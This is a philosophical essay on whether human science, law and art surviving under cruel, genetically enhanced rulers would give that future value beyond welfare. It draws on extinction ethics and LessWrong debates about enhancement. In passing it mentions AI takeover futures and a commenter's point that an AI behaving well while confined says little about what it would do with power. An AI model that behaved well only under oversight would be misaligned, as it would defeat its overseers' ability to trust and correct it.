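# Whether continuing human institutions and culture would give a future of enhanced humans value apart from human welfare

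## The argument and what it has to show

Philosophers who write about the long-run future disagree about why the survival of human civilization matters. Some think it matters only because of the lives people will lead. Others think the continuation of human projects such as science, law and art also matters. The disagreement bears on a future in which people use genetic or other technology to raise human abilities, above all intelligence, well beyond today's range. The online essay *How to Make Superbabies* describes the goal of having children who live decades longer than their peers, can do research worthy of a Nobel prize and rarely suffer from depression.

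Suppose enhanced humans of this sort come to run the world and treat everyone else badly. They take the land and the public offices, and they ignore unenhanced people's complaints for generations. Meanwhile, courts still cite old precedents, scientists finish experiments that their predecessors began, and theatres put on Sophocles. Does that future have any value beyond the good lives its rulers may be leading? An argument that it does runs as follows.

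1. Human projects, among them science, law, art and social life, have final value: they are worth having for their own sake and not only as means to something else.
2. Enhanced humans would continue those projects.
3. The harm that enhanced humans do to others does not remove the value of the projects.
4. So a future under enhanced humans has some value apart from anyone's welfare.

The argument is a reconstruction from separate debates about extinction, enhancement and the worth of culture. No single author appears to have stated all of it.

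### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 has the most support in print. Derek Parfit described people who think extinction would be so bad because it would cut off the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which he called, after Henry Sidgwick, the "ideal goods". Finneron-Burns quotes the passage in *‘Humanity’* while asking what the word "humanity" refers to. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) explores the idea that humanity itself has final value and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response, but he takes no stand on how strong the resulting reasons are. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops a remark by Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped with its long-term projects unfinished. Knutzen's main example is science, in which people with rather limited individual powers have found a way to learn about nature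 over many generations and are nowhere near done.

Frick, Knutzen and G. A. Cohen value different things. Frick values humanity itself, and Knutzen values getting further with a project. Cohen's "conservative valuing", which Mogensen mentions alongside Frick's view in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, favours keeping valuable things that already exist. Anyone who uses Frick's view to defend premise 1 still has to argue from the value of humanity to the value of what humans make. The most likely way to do so is through his list of what makes humanity special, which, as Finneron-Burns quotes it, includes the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge.

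Premise 3 has less support than the earlier premises. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against this whole family of views and collects the qualifications its defenders attach. Samuel Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue under conditions "conducive to human flourishing". Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think that later generations make the sacrifices of earlier ones worthwhile only if their members have lives worth living. Frick allows that if our nearer descendants' lives were not worth living, the reason to ensure humanity's survival "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled".

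Premise 3 stands if bad lives only outweigh a value, because the value is still there, but it is false if they cancel the value. Frick's sentence is consistent with either. The provisos also concern only how well future people live. They don't cover what some of those people do to others, which is the whole problem in the scenario of enhanced rule.

Knutzen's distinction between nonmoral and moral goods may help a defender of premise 3. On his view, nonmoral goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty make it worth continuing the human story at all, while moral goods such as fairness and the absence of exploitation concern how people ought to live if it does continue. A defender can then hold that a discovery keeps its worth in an unjust society, even though the injustice is more urgent. But Knutzen also makes the hope for further development depend on change being for the better, so his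 view does not permit enhanced rulers to do as they please.

### Welfare, final value and continuity

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Heathwood (2010) points out that people easily confuse what is good for someone with what is good, because it is usually a good thing when someone gets what is good for them. Welfarism is the view that only welfare, including how it is distributed, makes an outcome good or bad.

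In *Welfarism*, Bramble distinguishes pure welfarism, on which only levels of welfare count, from impure welfarism, on which other facts about welfare count too, such as who deserves it, how equally people share it and what sort of pleasure it consists in. An impure welfarist can hold that the rulers' pleasure in humiliating their subjects adds nothing to the world, or even makes it worse. So feeling that the scenario is worse than its sum of happiness suggests is not yet a reason to give up welfarism. But no welfarist can accept that the theatres improve this future in a way that has nothing to do with how anyone fares.

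Welfarism is attractive partly because most things that seem obviously good, such as health or prosperity, seem good chiefly because they improve lives. Bramble also quotes Simon Keller's worry that a non-welfarist may have to recommend making some people worse off to uphold a value that benefits nobody. That worry applies directly to premise 1 if keeping the theatres open makes the unenhanced worse off in any way.

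Frick uses "final value" to mean the value a thing has for its own sake, regardless of its use to anyone. Citing Christine Korsgaard, he distinguishes this from value that depends only on a thing's internal make-up. The distinction helps the argument because continuity is a relation to the past. A performance of Sophocles continues something only because of what came before it, but it can still be worth having for its own sake.

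Continuity here means the survival of institutions, practices and bodies of work through a chain of people who inherit, understand and develop them. Biological lineage, institutions and culture usually survive together, but several thought experiments separate them. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's power to reason. The lineage continues, but art and science end. She also recounts a case of Frick's in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but nobody inherits anything. In a third case, people upload their minds to computers, and the uploads keep making discoveries after the last human body has died. Culture can also outlive institutions, as when medieval jurists took up Roman law centuries after the western empire's courts had gone.

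Enhanced humans would descend from present people, so the human lineage would seem to continue even if biologists classified them as a new species. Nick Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, thinks such a change need not be a catastrophe. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and she concludes that humanity would have ended in a world where every life was wretched. Her definition does not make clear whether humanity would also have ended in a world where the rulers flourished and their subjects did not.

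Descent also doesn't guarantee the rest of premise 2. Enhanced rulers might find unenhanced science childish and the old plays dull. Knutzen also distinguishes preserving a culture from developing it, and rulers who guarded every museum but stopped all inquiry would preserve much of the culture without developing any of it. Premise 2 is a prediction about what enhanced rulers would care about, so it needs a separate argument.

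### Additive, conditional and instrumental readings

People who agree that continuity matters can mean different things by it. On the additive reading, continuity has final value that adds to the value of welfare, whatever the welfare is. If the rulers' mathematicians prove an old conjecture in the same year that their police clear a district of unenhanced families, the proof is worth exactly what it would be worth in a just state, and the evictions count separately as a loss.

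On the conditional reading, continuity has final value only if some condition holds, such as not depending on serious wrongdoing. Suppose a medical school continues a two-hundred-year-old line of research by experimenting on unenhanced people who cannot refuse. On this reading, the tradition has no final value, although it would have had it with willing volunteers.

On the instrumental reading, continuity matters only for its effects on welfare. A court with a long line of precedents keeps neighbours from feuding because they can predict its rulings. A new court with equally predictable rulings would prevent feuds just as well.

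Premise 3 is true on the additive reading. On the conditional reading, it is false whenever a project depends on the harm. On the instrumental reading, the argument already fails at premise 1.

Fanciullo's main objection is to the additive reading. Let W be the total welfare in a future, positive or negative, let V be the value that continuity adds, and count extinction as zero. Survival is then better than extinction when W + V > 0. Fanciullo asks how large V could be. Presumably it is too small to make an endless future of miserable lives better than extinction, or even one in which every life is barely not worth living. A future in which every life is barely worth living does seem better than extinction. If those lives are changed one at a time to lives barely not worth living, survival stops being better than extinction at some point, which depends on the size of V.

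If the change comes as soon as total welfare falls below zero, V amounts to the difference a single life makes, and it is hard to see why that would matter much. If it comes later, Fanciullo sees no principled reason to pick one point over the next. Defenders might say that over some range survival and extinction are "imprecisely equal", just as one may think that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius without thinking they were exactly equal. Fanciullo replies that survival must still become plainly worse at some point, and the same question arises about where that point is.

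The objection is serious, but it seems to prove less than he wants. The same difficulty arises in weighing any two unlike goods, and the lack of an exact exchange rate between liberty and prosperity does not show that either is worthless. The objection does show that a defender of the additive reading needs to give some account of how large V is.

A later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), divides the field into "outright" and "conditional" value views, which correspond closely to the additive and conditional readings. It argues that the recent objections cause trouble for outright views but that many conditional views escape them. However, the result depends on the condition. Fanciullo considers one on which humanity has its extra value as long as total welfare is not negative. A future in which a large and happy class of enhanced rulers treated a minority atrociously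 could meet this condition, and continuity would then have its full extra value. A condition about wrongdoing would rule that future out, but most old institutions have some injustice in their past, so its defenders have to say how much wrongdoing is too much and how closely the project must depend on it.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The argument concludes only that the future contains something of value, and one good string quartet might be enough for that. People who find the argument attractive often seem to want stronger conclusions that don't follow from it: that this future is better than extinction, that it is better than an AI takeover, or that it is good.

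If W is −100 and V is 10, the future contains something of value but is still worse than extinction. Fanciullo's example of miserable lives without end is such a case, and he thinks extinction would clearly be preferable.

The comparison with an AI takeover, a future in which AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans, depends heavily on what the AI systems then do. Finneron-Burns imagines conscious machines that are cultured, make scientific discoveries and have something like flourishing lives. Bostrom thinks such beings could count as part of humanity, and Toby Ord apparently agrees. Finneron-Burns disagrees, and cites Bernard Williams's thought that it can matter to us that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. If Bostrom is right, an appeal to culture gives human rulers no automatic advantage over machines. If the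 machines continued nothing like human culture, the appeal would support the human rulers, but we would still have to weigh it against any suffering in each future.

A future can be better than extinction and still not be "good". Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, who can never rebuild. A classical total utilitarian would rank this above extinction if the survivors' lives were worth living, but she suspects that most people would ask what the point was. High totals of happiness can mislead too. Owen Clifton observes, in an abstract published by Queen's University, that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia.

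Having a reason to continue something is also different from its continuation being impartially good. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, while the impartial reasons will probably favour extinction. If he is right, a scientist living under the rule of enhanced humans could have good reason to finish her life's work even if, from an impartial standpoint, her world ought to end.

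### Two futures with equal welfare

We can test whether continuity adds value by comparing two futures with equal welfare, distributed in the same way, where only one has continuity. Bramble recounts a similar comparison that W. D. Ross used for a different purpose. Ross imagined two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. Since the totals match, the preference has to come from something else.

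In one possible future, Inheritance, physicists learn what earlier physicists found out and add to it. In another, Fresh Start, every generation loses the archives and begins again, but people live exactly as well as in Inheritance because they find satisfaction elsewhere. Welfarism implies that the two futures are equally good. Anyone who thinks Inheritance is better, for reasons that don't depend on how anyone fares, has rejected both welfarism and the instrumental reading.

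A variation on the test separates the other two readings. Both futures now contain an oppressed class that suffers to the same degree. In Inheritance the oppression keeps the laboratories running, while in Fresh Start it supports nothing that lasts. Inheritance is still better by the same margin on the additive reading, but on the conditional reading it is no longer better. Under either verdict, both futures could still be worse than extinction, because the test isolates only what continuity contributes.

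The obvious difficulty is that culture normally affects welfare. Plays give pleasure and medicine saves lives, so a real society that lost its traditions would almost certainly be worse off. We can stipulate that the people of Fresh Start have other goods that compensate for the loss, but this is hard to imagine, and a reader who pictures them as bored will prefer Inheritance for reasons any welfarist would accept.

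How much compensation they need also depends on what welfare is. The encyclopedia entry *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. If welfare is pleasure, other pleasures can make up for those lost. If it is getting what one wants, people who want their work to outlast them may lose out in Fresh Start. If knowledge belongs on the objective list, losing physics itself reduces welfare, and something else on the list has to make up for it.

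Two examples from the literature come close to comparing outcomes with equal welfare, but neither quite does. Frick notes that a perfectionist, someone who thinks excellence good in itself, may hold that van Gogh and Kafka made the world better however their own lives went. This sets aside the artists' welfare but not their audiences'. Bramble describes a generation in which nobody wants humanity to continue and everyone agrees to be the last. The decision seems very bad, though it is hard to say for whom. But the people who never exist would have been well off, so a welfarist who counts added happy lives as a gain can explain why the decision is bad without appealing to continuity.

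Susan Wolf comes closest, on a small scale. She argues that there is so much great art that no single work makes anyone better off on balance, except perhaps its maker, since another just as good would have taken its place. She still thinks such works are valuable. Bramble replies that without van Gogh's *Sunflowers* many people would be worse off in one respect, even if something else made up for it, and that this is enough for a welfarist to count the painting as valuable. Wolf also doubts that great works could do us as much good as they do unless they had value independently of us. If she is right, the test is harder to run, because some of the welfare in Inheritance depends on the value that the test is meant to isolate, and the people of Fresh Start would need compensation for that welfare as well.

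## The 2025 dispute over genetically enhanced children

Philosophers can ask what continuity adds when welfare is held fixed, but people who argue about actual genetic enhancement mostly argue about welfare itself, especially whether much cleverer people would treat everyone else well. One such argument followed *How to Make Superbabies*, a February 2025 post that drew more than 360 comments on LessWrong, a forum whose members worry a good deal about AI. Its pseudonymous author, GeneSmith, trained as a software developer and runs a startup that works on editing many places in a genome at once.

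The proposal draws on research into which single-letter changes in DNA affect traits such as diabetes risk or the chance of finishing college. GeneSmith argues that anyone who could make such changes safely and reliably in embryos could produce very healthy and gifted children. The plan is also meant to help with the danger from AI. Many people on the forum expect AI systems much more capable than humans to be lethal unless someone solves alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people want. GeneSmith sketched a world in which people deliberately delay building these systems. Supporters hoped that some of the enhanced children would grow up clever, caring and wise enough to work on alignment without needing to be persuaded.

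As of 2026, available technology falls far short of this. Clinics can read the DNA of several embryos from one couple and give each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Companies already sell these scores to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. Existing scores for IQ explain less than a fifth of the variance between people, and the scores vary about half as much among siblings as in the population, measured by variance. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore gain at most about 1.54 × 15 × √(0.2 ÷ 2) ≈ 7 points over picking one at random, and probably less, because the scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Editing could in principle go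 further, but medical research on editing embryos has so far been quite different from what enhancement would need. More than 40 countries also prohibit genetic changes that a child would pass on, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, which argues against the technology.

One person on the forum thought that $200 million to $1 billion could bring strong enhancement within five or ten years, and another thought it would take about fifty. On either estimate, the children would then still need time to grow up.

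### What enhanced people would share with everyone else

An early commenter worried that the children might solve alignment and then run the world themselves, as smarter versions of today's would-be emperors. The main reply was that engineered people would still have the other traits that make people human, including fear, love, guilt, empathy and language. They would need years of care in childhood and depend heavily on culture that other people pass on, much of it in person. They also could not improve themselves as an AI might, because skulls have a fixed size, nobody can run a brain on a computer to test changes, and a person can't multiply their own thinking power by ten. GeneSmith agreed that these limits on self-improvement were a huge advantage, but expected runaway improvement to become a concern over several generations.

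Guilt and empathy are reasons to predict that enhanced people would be kind. Language and dependence on inherited culture are reasons to predict that they would carry on human projects, even if they were cruel. An enhanced child who grows up to be a tyrant will still have learned to talk from somebody, read books by unenhanced authors and studied physics with a teacher. This is the best support in the discussion for the premise that enhanced humans would continue science, law and art. The commenter instead used it to argue that new people would be open to working out shared values with existing ones. That inference is weaker, because children also learn from their elders to despise certain people.

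The limits on self-improvement affect how quickly enhanced people could outstrip everyone else. One critic replied that early humans had no capacity for runaway self-improvement relative to apes either, yet apes still fared badly. The critic also guessed that videos of superhuman six-year-olds would be enough to start an international race to make more of them. Slow change gives other people more time to respond, but it doesn't affect whether a bad regime would be worth having once it arrived.

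Parents could in principle select for kindness as well as intelligence. When a commenter asked about this, someone who worked on the post's modelling answered that scientists know very little about the genetics of traits like empathy. Much of the variation in personality seems to come from combinations of genes rather than effects that add up, so predicting it would need data from at least a few million people. The commenter thought this sounded a lot like AI, in that people were pressing ahead with raising ability, which was easy, when making the result benevolent was hard.

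Another concern was what parents would choose. The people most willing to go through the procedure might be unusually interested in power, and a few of them could be enough to cause trouble. One reply was that few parents would willingly raise a psychopath, since living with one would be so unpleasant. The critic answered that parents interested in power would have nannies raise the child.

### Whether people are good only under restraint

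A more general objection came from a commenter who did not believe that most people are kind by default. On this view, people with badly conflicting aims can live together decently because institutions such as markets and the rule of law reward decent behaviour, and because inequalities are usually too small for one person to found a separate society. Very large differences in ability would remove that second safeguard and strain the institutions. The commenter concluded that enhancement without institutional reform would by default make things a lot worse.

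Another critic drew on AI safety to argue that an AI system's good behavior while confined is weak evidence of what it would do with power. The same may be true of humans, since most of the nice people anyone meets have never had much power without having to answer for it. This critic wanted to start from the grim historical record of how people with far weaker technology have treated genetically distinct populations.

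Defenders answered that many people, perhaps most, turn out nice without anyone controlling them, and that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they gain intelligence and options. One said that Hitler was no genius and that the smartest people in history seem more likely to have done good. This defender also doubted that smart people take control, since the most powerful political offices don't go to the people with the highest IQs.

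The evidence is weak on both sides. Gifted people today live under the same laws as everyone else and among people who are nearly their equals, so we can infer little from their behavior about what would happen without those conditions. Colonial conquest is also an imperfect comparison, because the conquerors had not grown up in the families of the people they conquered. The first enhanced children would have unenhanced parents, and probably unenhanced siblings and teachers. Those ties would presumably restrain the first generation more than the fourth.

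The argument about institutions concerns how enhanced people would behave, but it also implies that institutions matter because they restrain people, which fits the instrumental reading of continuity. If the point of law is to restrain people who would otherwise harm each other, courts that keep citing old precedents while ignoring the complaints of unenhanced people have lost most of their purpose. On the additive reading, a fine body of legal doctrine keeps whatever final value it has even when it no longer protects anybody. So someone who predicts that enhanced rule would go well because institutions restrain people needs a further argument to treat the mere survival of those institutions as a consolation if it goes badly.

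One commenter wanted prison sentences for people who modify intelligence without also selecting for concern for others. The commenter who doubted that people are kind by default would rather solve AI alignment first and let AI systems design a legal order in which genetic enhancement was safe. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes a guide for legislation on engineering eggs, sperm and embryos, meant to make the technology beneficial to most people and acceptable to nearly everyone. A related proposal in the discussion would give parents wide but not unlimited freedom. Blind parents could choose to have a blind child, and parents could choose a difficult personality of a kind that often goes with creative genius. They could not choose a personality close to that of a violent psychopath, or traits meant to make the child suffer. Its proponent expected some bad choices to correct themselves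 over time, as grown children spoke up about what their parents had chosen for them.

These rules cover which children people may have, but the objection was about how power should be shared between those children and everyone else, which the rules don't settle. The Center for Genetics and Society also warns of new inequality, discrimination and conflict. Giving all parents the same freedom would help with these problems only if nearly all parents could afford to use it.

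Another commenter objected that engineering the germline would probably destroy most of what its supporters were trying to save, because it would set groups against each other. The comment doesn't say what was to be saved. If it was lives and safety, the objection is another prediction about welfare. If it was civilization, the objection is to the claim that enhanced humans would continue human projects, because a long war between enhanced factions could burn the archives and close the laboratories. If that happened, the claim would be false, and it would no longer matter whether harm cancels the value of those projects.

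### The commenters' numbers

Several people gave numerical estimates of how far humans can be trusted. All of the estimates are guesses, and the person who made the first one said so.

| What the commenter was estimating | Guess |
| --- | --- |
| People who are kind, or at least do no active harm even given the choice | 99% |
| A similar share, after allowing for psychopaths and narcissists | 90% at most |
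| People who are not sociopaths | 97% |
| People inclined to avoid teaming up with sociopaths | about 60% |
| Americans who would support active efforts to harm the commenter or people the commenter cares about | at least 20% |
| People who could own an obedient superintelligence without causing suffering on a vast scale | at most 5% |
| The same, from a more optimistic commenter | at most 50 to 60%, and 25 to 30% in practice |

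The first and sixth figures could both be true, even though they look inconsistent, because they describe different situations. The 99% figure is about ordinary life, where harming others usually has bad consequences for the person who does it and is not very tempting. The 5% figure is about a person whose AI system is far more capable than any human and does whatever its owner wants. Enhanced rulers would be somewhere between these two cases, but nobody in the exchange had a way to determine where.

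A high share of decent people also doesn't guarantee a decent regime, as the person who guessed 97% and 60% was pointing out. If only 3% of people are sociopaths but about two in five would be willing to work with them, a ruthless leader has plenty of recruits. This seems a more accurate description of how cruel regimes have worked than a count of sociopaths alone.

The 5% figure depends on what obedience means. A defender asked whether the superintelligence would carry out its owner's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what the person would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. If so, the figure implies that with more than 95% of living people as owner, the expected result would be worse than extinction. The defender could not see why so many people would want, on reflection, a world with more suffering than happiness. The person who gave the figure agreed only that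 the system would be an extension of its owner's will. If it would act on its owner's bad temper as readily as on their considered judgement, 5% is less surprising, though still very low.

One critic asked someone with forecasting experience to spend a few hours estimating the chance of disaster from enhanced humans and from AI, then publish the results and invite others to criticize them. That would improve on the table. But even a perfect forecast of how enhanced rulers would behave would not settle how much a future under cruel ones would be worth.

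### Rulers who would be worse than extinction

A few commenters thought a future under cruel rulers could have a value far below zero. One would rather be turned into paperclips, the forum's stock image for an AI that kills everyone while pursuing some pointless goal, than live under a god-emperor who could order an obedient AI to torture people for fun. Another thought enhanced humans were a worse bet than AI because nearly every human mind has some sadism and will to power. This person thought that to make enhancement safe, parents would have to raise empathy by at least five standard deviations and lower sadism by ten. The same commenter called extinction infinitely better, in relative terms, than the worst futures.

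A defender asked for the ratio behind that last claim. Let U stand for how good an outcome is, and let

R = [U(extinction) − U(worst future)] ÷ [U(best future) − U(extinction)].

If the worst future is only finitely bad, R can't be infinite unless extinction is exactly as good as the best future, which hardly anyone believes. R determines how much risk is acceptable. If enhancement leads to the worst future with probability p and to the best one otherwise, it has higher expected value than extinction when p is less than 1 ÷ (1 + R).

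This calculation can also include the value of continuity. If, counting only welfare, extinction is worth 0, the best future 100 and the worst −900, then R is 9 and the gamble beats extinction when p is below 10%. Now suppose that human projects survive in both futures and that their survival is worth 10. On the additive reading, each future gains 10 and the acceptable risk rises to 11%. On the conditional reading, if the condition rules out the tyrant's future, only the best future gains and the acceptable risk is about 10.9%. The two readings hardly differ here, and neither matters much compared with the disagreement about how likely the tyrant is.

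Continuity could make the tyranny itself better than extinction only if it were worth more than 900, nine times the welfare of the best future. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how highly someone would have to value culture for it to make up for a future as bad as the one these commenters had in mind. Culture would not have to be worth as much to make up for a milder bad future.

None of the defenders replied that the god-emperor's future would at least keep science and literature going. They argued that it was unlikely.

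### Amplifying intelligence to survive

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has written two essays on whether it would raise or lower the risk that AI kills everyone. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the case that it would lower the risk. He partly defers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees amplification as perhaps the main way out if governments can delay advanced AI for a while, because very clever people might then solve alignment. As Benson-Tilsen reports it, Yudkowsky's hope rests on what such people could do about AI, and doesn't depend on any view about the worth of a society they ruled.

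Benson-Tilsen also uses the "reversal test", from Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. Making people less intelligent would presumably not lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He grants that this isn't a proof. The argument is also more convincing for a rise that everyone shares than for a rise in a small group. Applying the test to the gap between groups would mean first asking whether making people more equal in ability would lower the risk of domination, and it easily could.

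He argues more generally that empowering people is good, with exceptions such as people who sell cigarettes or leaded petrol. In his view, more intelligence would bring abundance, which would give people less reason to gamble on AI and more room to care about others and the long term. He cites a centuries-long trend towards better health, less war and more liberty, which he thinks material abundance may explain. The critics of enhancement had drawn the opposite lesson from history. Both sides can find support in the same centuries, because industrial countries became richer and freer at home while they ruled other peoples by force.

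The essay comes closest to the scenario of enhanced rule when it discusses access. Benson-Tilsen writes that societies keep dangerous people in check because strong moral majorities regulate those who deviate. If only a few people can use a technology that empowers its users, people who already deviate might capture it and escape regulation, or the few who have it might start to deviate. Wide access would instead strengthen the majority, and he makes this part of his case conditional on it. Without wide access, he sees a danger that an enhanced ruling class would mistreat everyone else. His argument therefore does not support the claim that such a future would still have value.

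In the sequel, Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons on the other side. He assumes open access, partly because he thinks restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. One reason is that cleverer people might speed up AI research more than its regulation, because research depends more on difficult ideas. Regulation might then fail suddenly, once researchers could evade it. He doesn't believe every reason he lists, but says that some give him real pause. In the discussion that followed, one reader estimated that about 11 million people had a higher IQ than his own presumed 145, and observed that almost none of them were doing anything about the danger from AI. Another reader said that the figure was much too high. Even a lower figure would suggest that good judgement about what to work on doesn't increase much with IQ. Benson-Tilsen replied that judgement probably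 needs both intelligence and other traits that nobody yet knows how to identify, and that more intelligence would still help people who had those traits.

Everyone in the exchange treats intelligence as a means to survival. If amplifying intelligence lowers the risk of extinction, that is a reason to want it on almost any view of why survival matters, including a purely welfarist one.

### Preferring one's own kind

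Nina Panickssery, also writing on LessWrong, opposes "successionism", the view that it would be fine, or even good, for sufficiently advanced and benevolent AI systems to replace humanity. She wants a human future because she prefers her own kind. She thinks biology gave her that preference, as it gave her a preference for her relatives over strangers with similar traits. Her reason does not depend on a prediction about kindness or a theory about the value of culture.

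She doesn't claim that the universe is better for containing her descendants. In the discussion, she agreed that it would be hard to justify valuing one's own likeness as part of an objective account of the good. She compared this to preferring her own family to other people's, when it would be odd to say that others should prefer hers too. She hopes people will cooperate to prevent humanity's end. Most people want their descendants to exist, so they can work together without first agreeing on a moral theory.

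One reader objected that biology also gave him a drive to defeat and hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to restrain. Having a drive doesn't mean endorsing it. Another reader answered that the comparison was unfair, because an urge to hurt opponents interferes with other things a person cares about, while a preference for one's own kind need not. The first reader replied that this preference does interfere in his case, since he also cares about happiness in all its forms and a diversity of minds, and a world with no room for other sentient beings would have less of both. The objection shows that the preference needs some endorsement beyond its biological origin. But people do endorse their love for their children, and few feel they need an argument to do so.

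Panickssery's account of what moves people, if correct, may partly explain the appeal of the claim that a future under enhanced humans keeps some value. Someone who would choose a human tyranny over rule by equally cruel machines might say that the humans would at least keep the theatres open, when their actual motive is that the tyrants would be our own kind. Comparing two other futures would help to separate these motives. In one, enhanced descendants of present people have lost all interest in human science, art and law. In the other, beings with no human ancestors have learned all of it from us and carry it on with care. Welfare is the same in both. Someone who prefers their own kind would favour the first future, while someone who values continuity for its own sake would favour the second.

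It is less clear whether Panickssery's preference extends to enhanced people who rule badly. They would be our descendants, but so would the people they mistreated. Someone who expects their own grandchildren to be unenhanced could oppose such a regime for the same kind of reason Panickssery gives. One reader took her to be worried about a similar future, in which people are no longer allowed to have unenhanced children because most of humanity sees it as child abuse. Even if the rulers in that future were kind and its institutions intact, a person with her preference could still feel that her own kind had come to an end.

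## A world with no next generation

A preference for one's own kind is one reason to want humanity to continue. Scheffler (2012) argues for another in his lectures *The Afterlife*, that much of what people do now would lose its point if nobody lived after them. By "afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die. A revised version of the lectures appeared as the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies from four other philosophers.

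### The asteroid

Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences. He also thinks few people would weigh the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture and oppression to decide whether the news was bad. So we seem to care about more than getting the best consequences. Most of us would simply feel dismay, partly because we want the people and things we value to last.

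Scheffler then asks what people would go on doing. A project is especially at risk if success may be a long way off, or if its value lies in benefits to many people over a long time. Cancer research has both features, and political reform and work on earthquake safety have at least one. People would probably also have fewer children if they knew those children would die within a month of their parents. Scheffler is less sure about novels and basic research in the humanities, and he thinks comfort and pleasure would be least at risk.

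Unsurprisingly, people give up on goals they can't reach, but Scheffler is interested in the comparison with their own deaths. Cancer researchers know they may well die before anyone finds a cure, and they carry on cheerfully. They would lose heart, though, if everyone else were about to die too. Scheffler concludes that in this respect the survival of other people matters more to us than our own. He considers the objection that oxygen is also a condition of anything mattering to us. But a lack of oxygen would kill us, whereas the coming end of humanity would seem to us a reason to think our work less important.

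### Nobody dies early

The asteroid kills the people you love, and horror at their deaths could by itself explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. There are no victims to grieve for, because everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan and the people who are never born are not particular individuals. If we would still find this prospect terrible, concern for victims can't be the reason. Scheffler allows that some particular attachments could still contribute to our reaction, because nations and traditions would also die out and their members would mourn them.

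In the novel, most people sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex. The narrator, an Oxford don, tries to take pleasure in books, music and wine but rarely manages it. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them. The conjecture doesn't depend on all of the novel's details, and he admits that it is speculation.

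The despair might have simpler explanations. The people in the novel may be in shock, since they grew up expecting humanity to go on. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably have lacked confidence from the start. The people in the novel may also fear a miserable old age, with no younger people to run the economy or nurse the sick. Scheffler answers that we would still see the situation as a catastrophe even if robots looked after everyone well. Both replies seem plausible, but they rely on the same kind of intuition as the original case.

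Some things would still matter in the infertile world. People would want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. A Monopoly player might still want to put a hotel on a square, because that only ever mattered within the game.

Scheffler distinguishes three things that might depend on a human future: whether our activities matter to us, whether they are valuable, and whether we are justified in valuing them. If the conjecture is true, it directly supports only the claim about what matters to us. He then imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity has a future. They would not expect the drug to make their work worthwhile again, so they seem to believe that the value of their work depends on humanity actually having a future. They could still be wrong, though Scheffler finds this implausible in the case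 of cancer research. He sees something to be said on both sides when a historian loses heart over a planned study of Bulgarian military history.

### The replies to Scheffler

Susan Wolf thinks we would often be wrong to lose heart. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that the news would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". She and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his death. Wolf thinks he would still have time and reason to do useful homework, just as adults would have reason to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

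Harry Frankfurt's reply concerns things we value for their own sake. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* quotes him as saying that producing a marvellous painting or string quartet may be enormously satisfying to the artist even if there will soon be nobody to admire it. Altshuler answers that someone can believe philosophy is valuable in itself and still see no point in writing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island that the sea will swallow before anyone finds it, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time there writing a response to Scheffler. The example is good evidence about motivation, but it doesn't show that the unread response would be worthless. Altshuler also notes that Frankfurt could say the castaway needs living readers but not future ones.

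Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, has a better case for testing whether future people are needed. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with others. Halfway through, she learns that humanity is infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it exactly as much as she had expected. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value the work less, though he grants that reasonable people may disagree. He also thinks most people's jobs and hobbies are aimed mainly at people already alive. Those whose projects did fail could take up others that were just as meaningful. It could still be appropriate for them to lament the end of humanity, even if their own lives went no worse.

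Seana Shiffrin accepts much of Scheffler's conjecture but explains the despair differently. According to reading notes from 2014 on her reply and Niko Kolodny's, she thinks the worst loss would be the practice of valuing things and acting for reasons. Particular valuable things end all the time, sometimes properly, but in the doomsday case they end for no reason or for bad ones. She would find our extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and appreciated what we had valued and why. She also points out that we care more about the future than the past. Discovering that aliens had made us recently and planted evidence of a long history would be unsettling, but much less bad than learning that we had no future.

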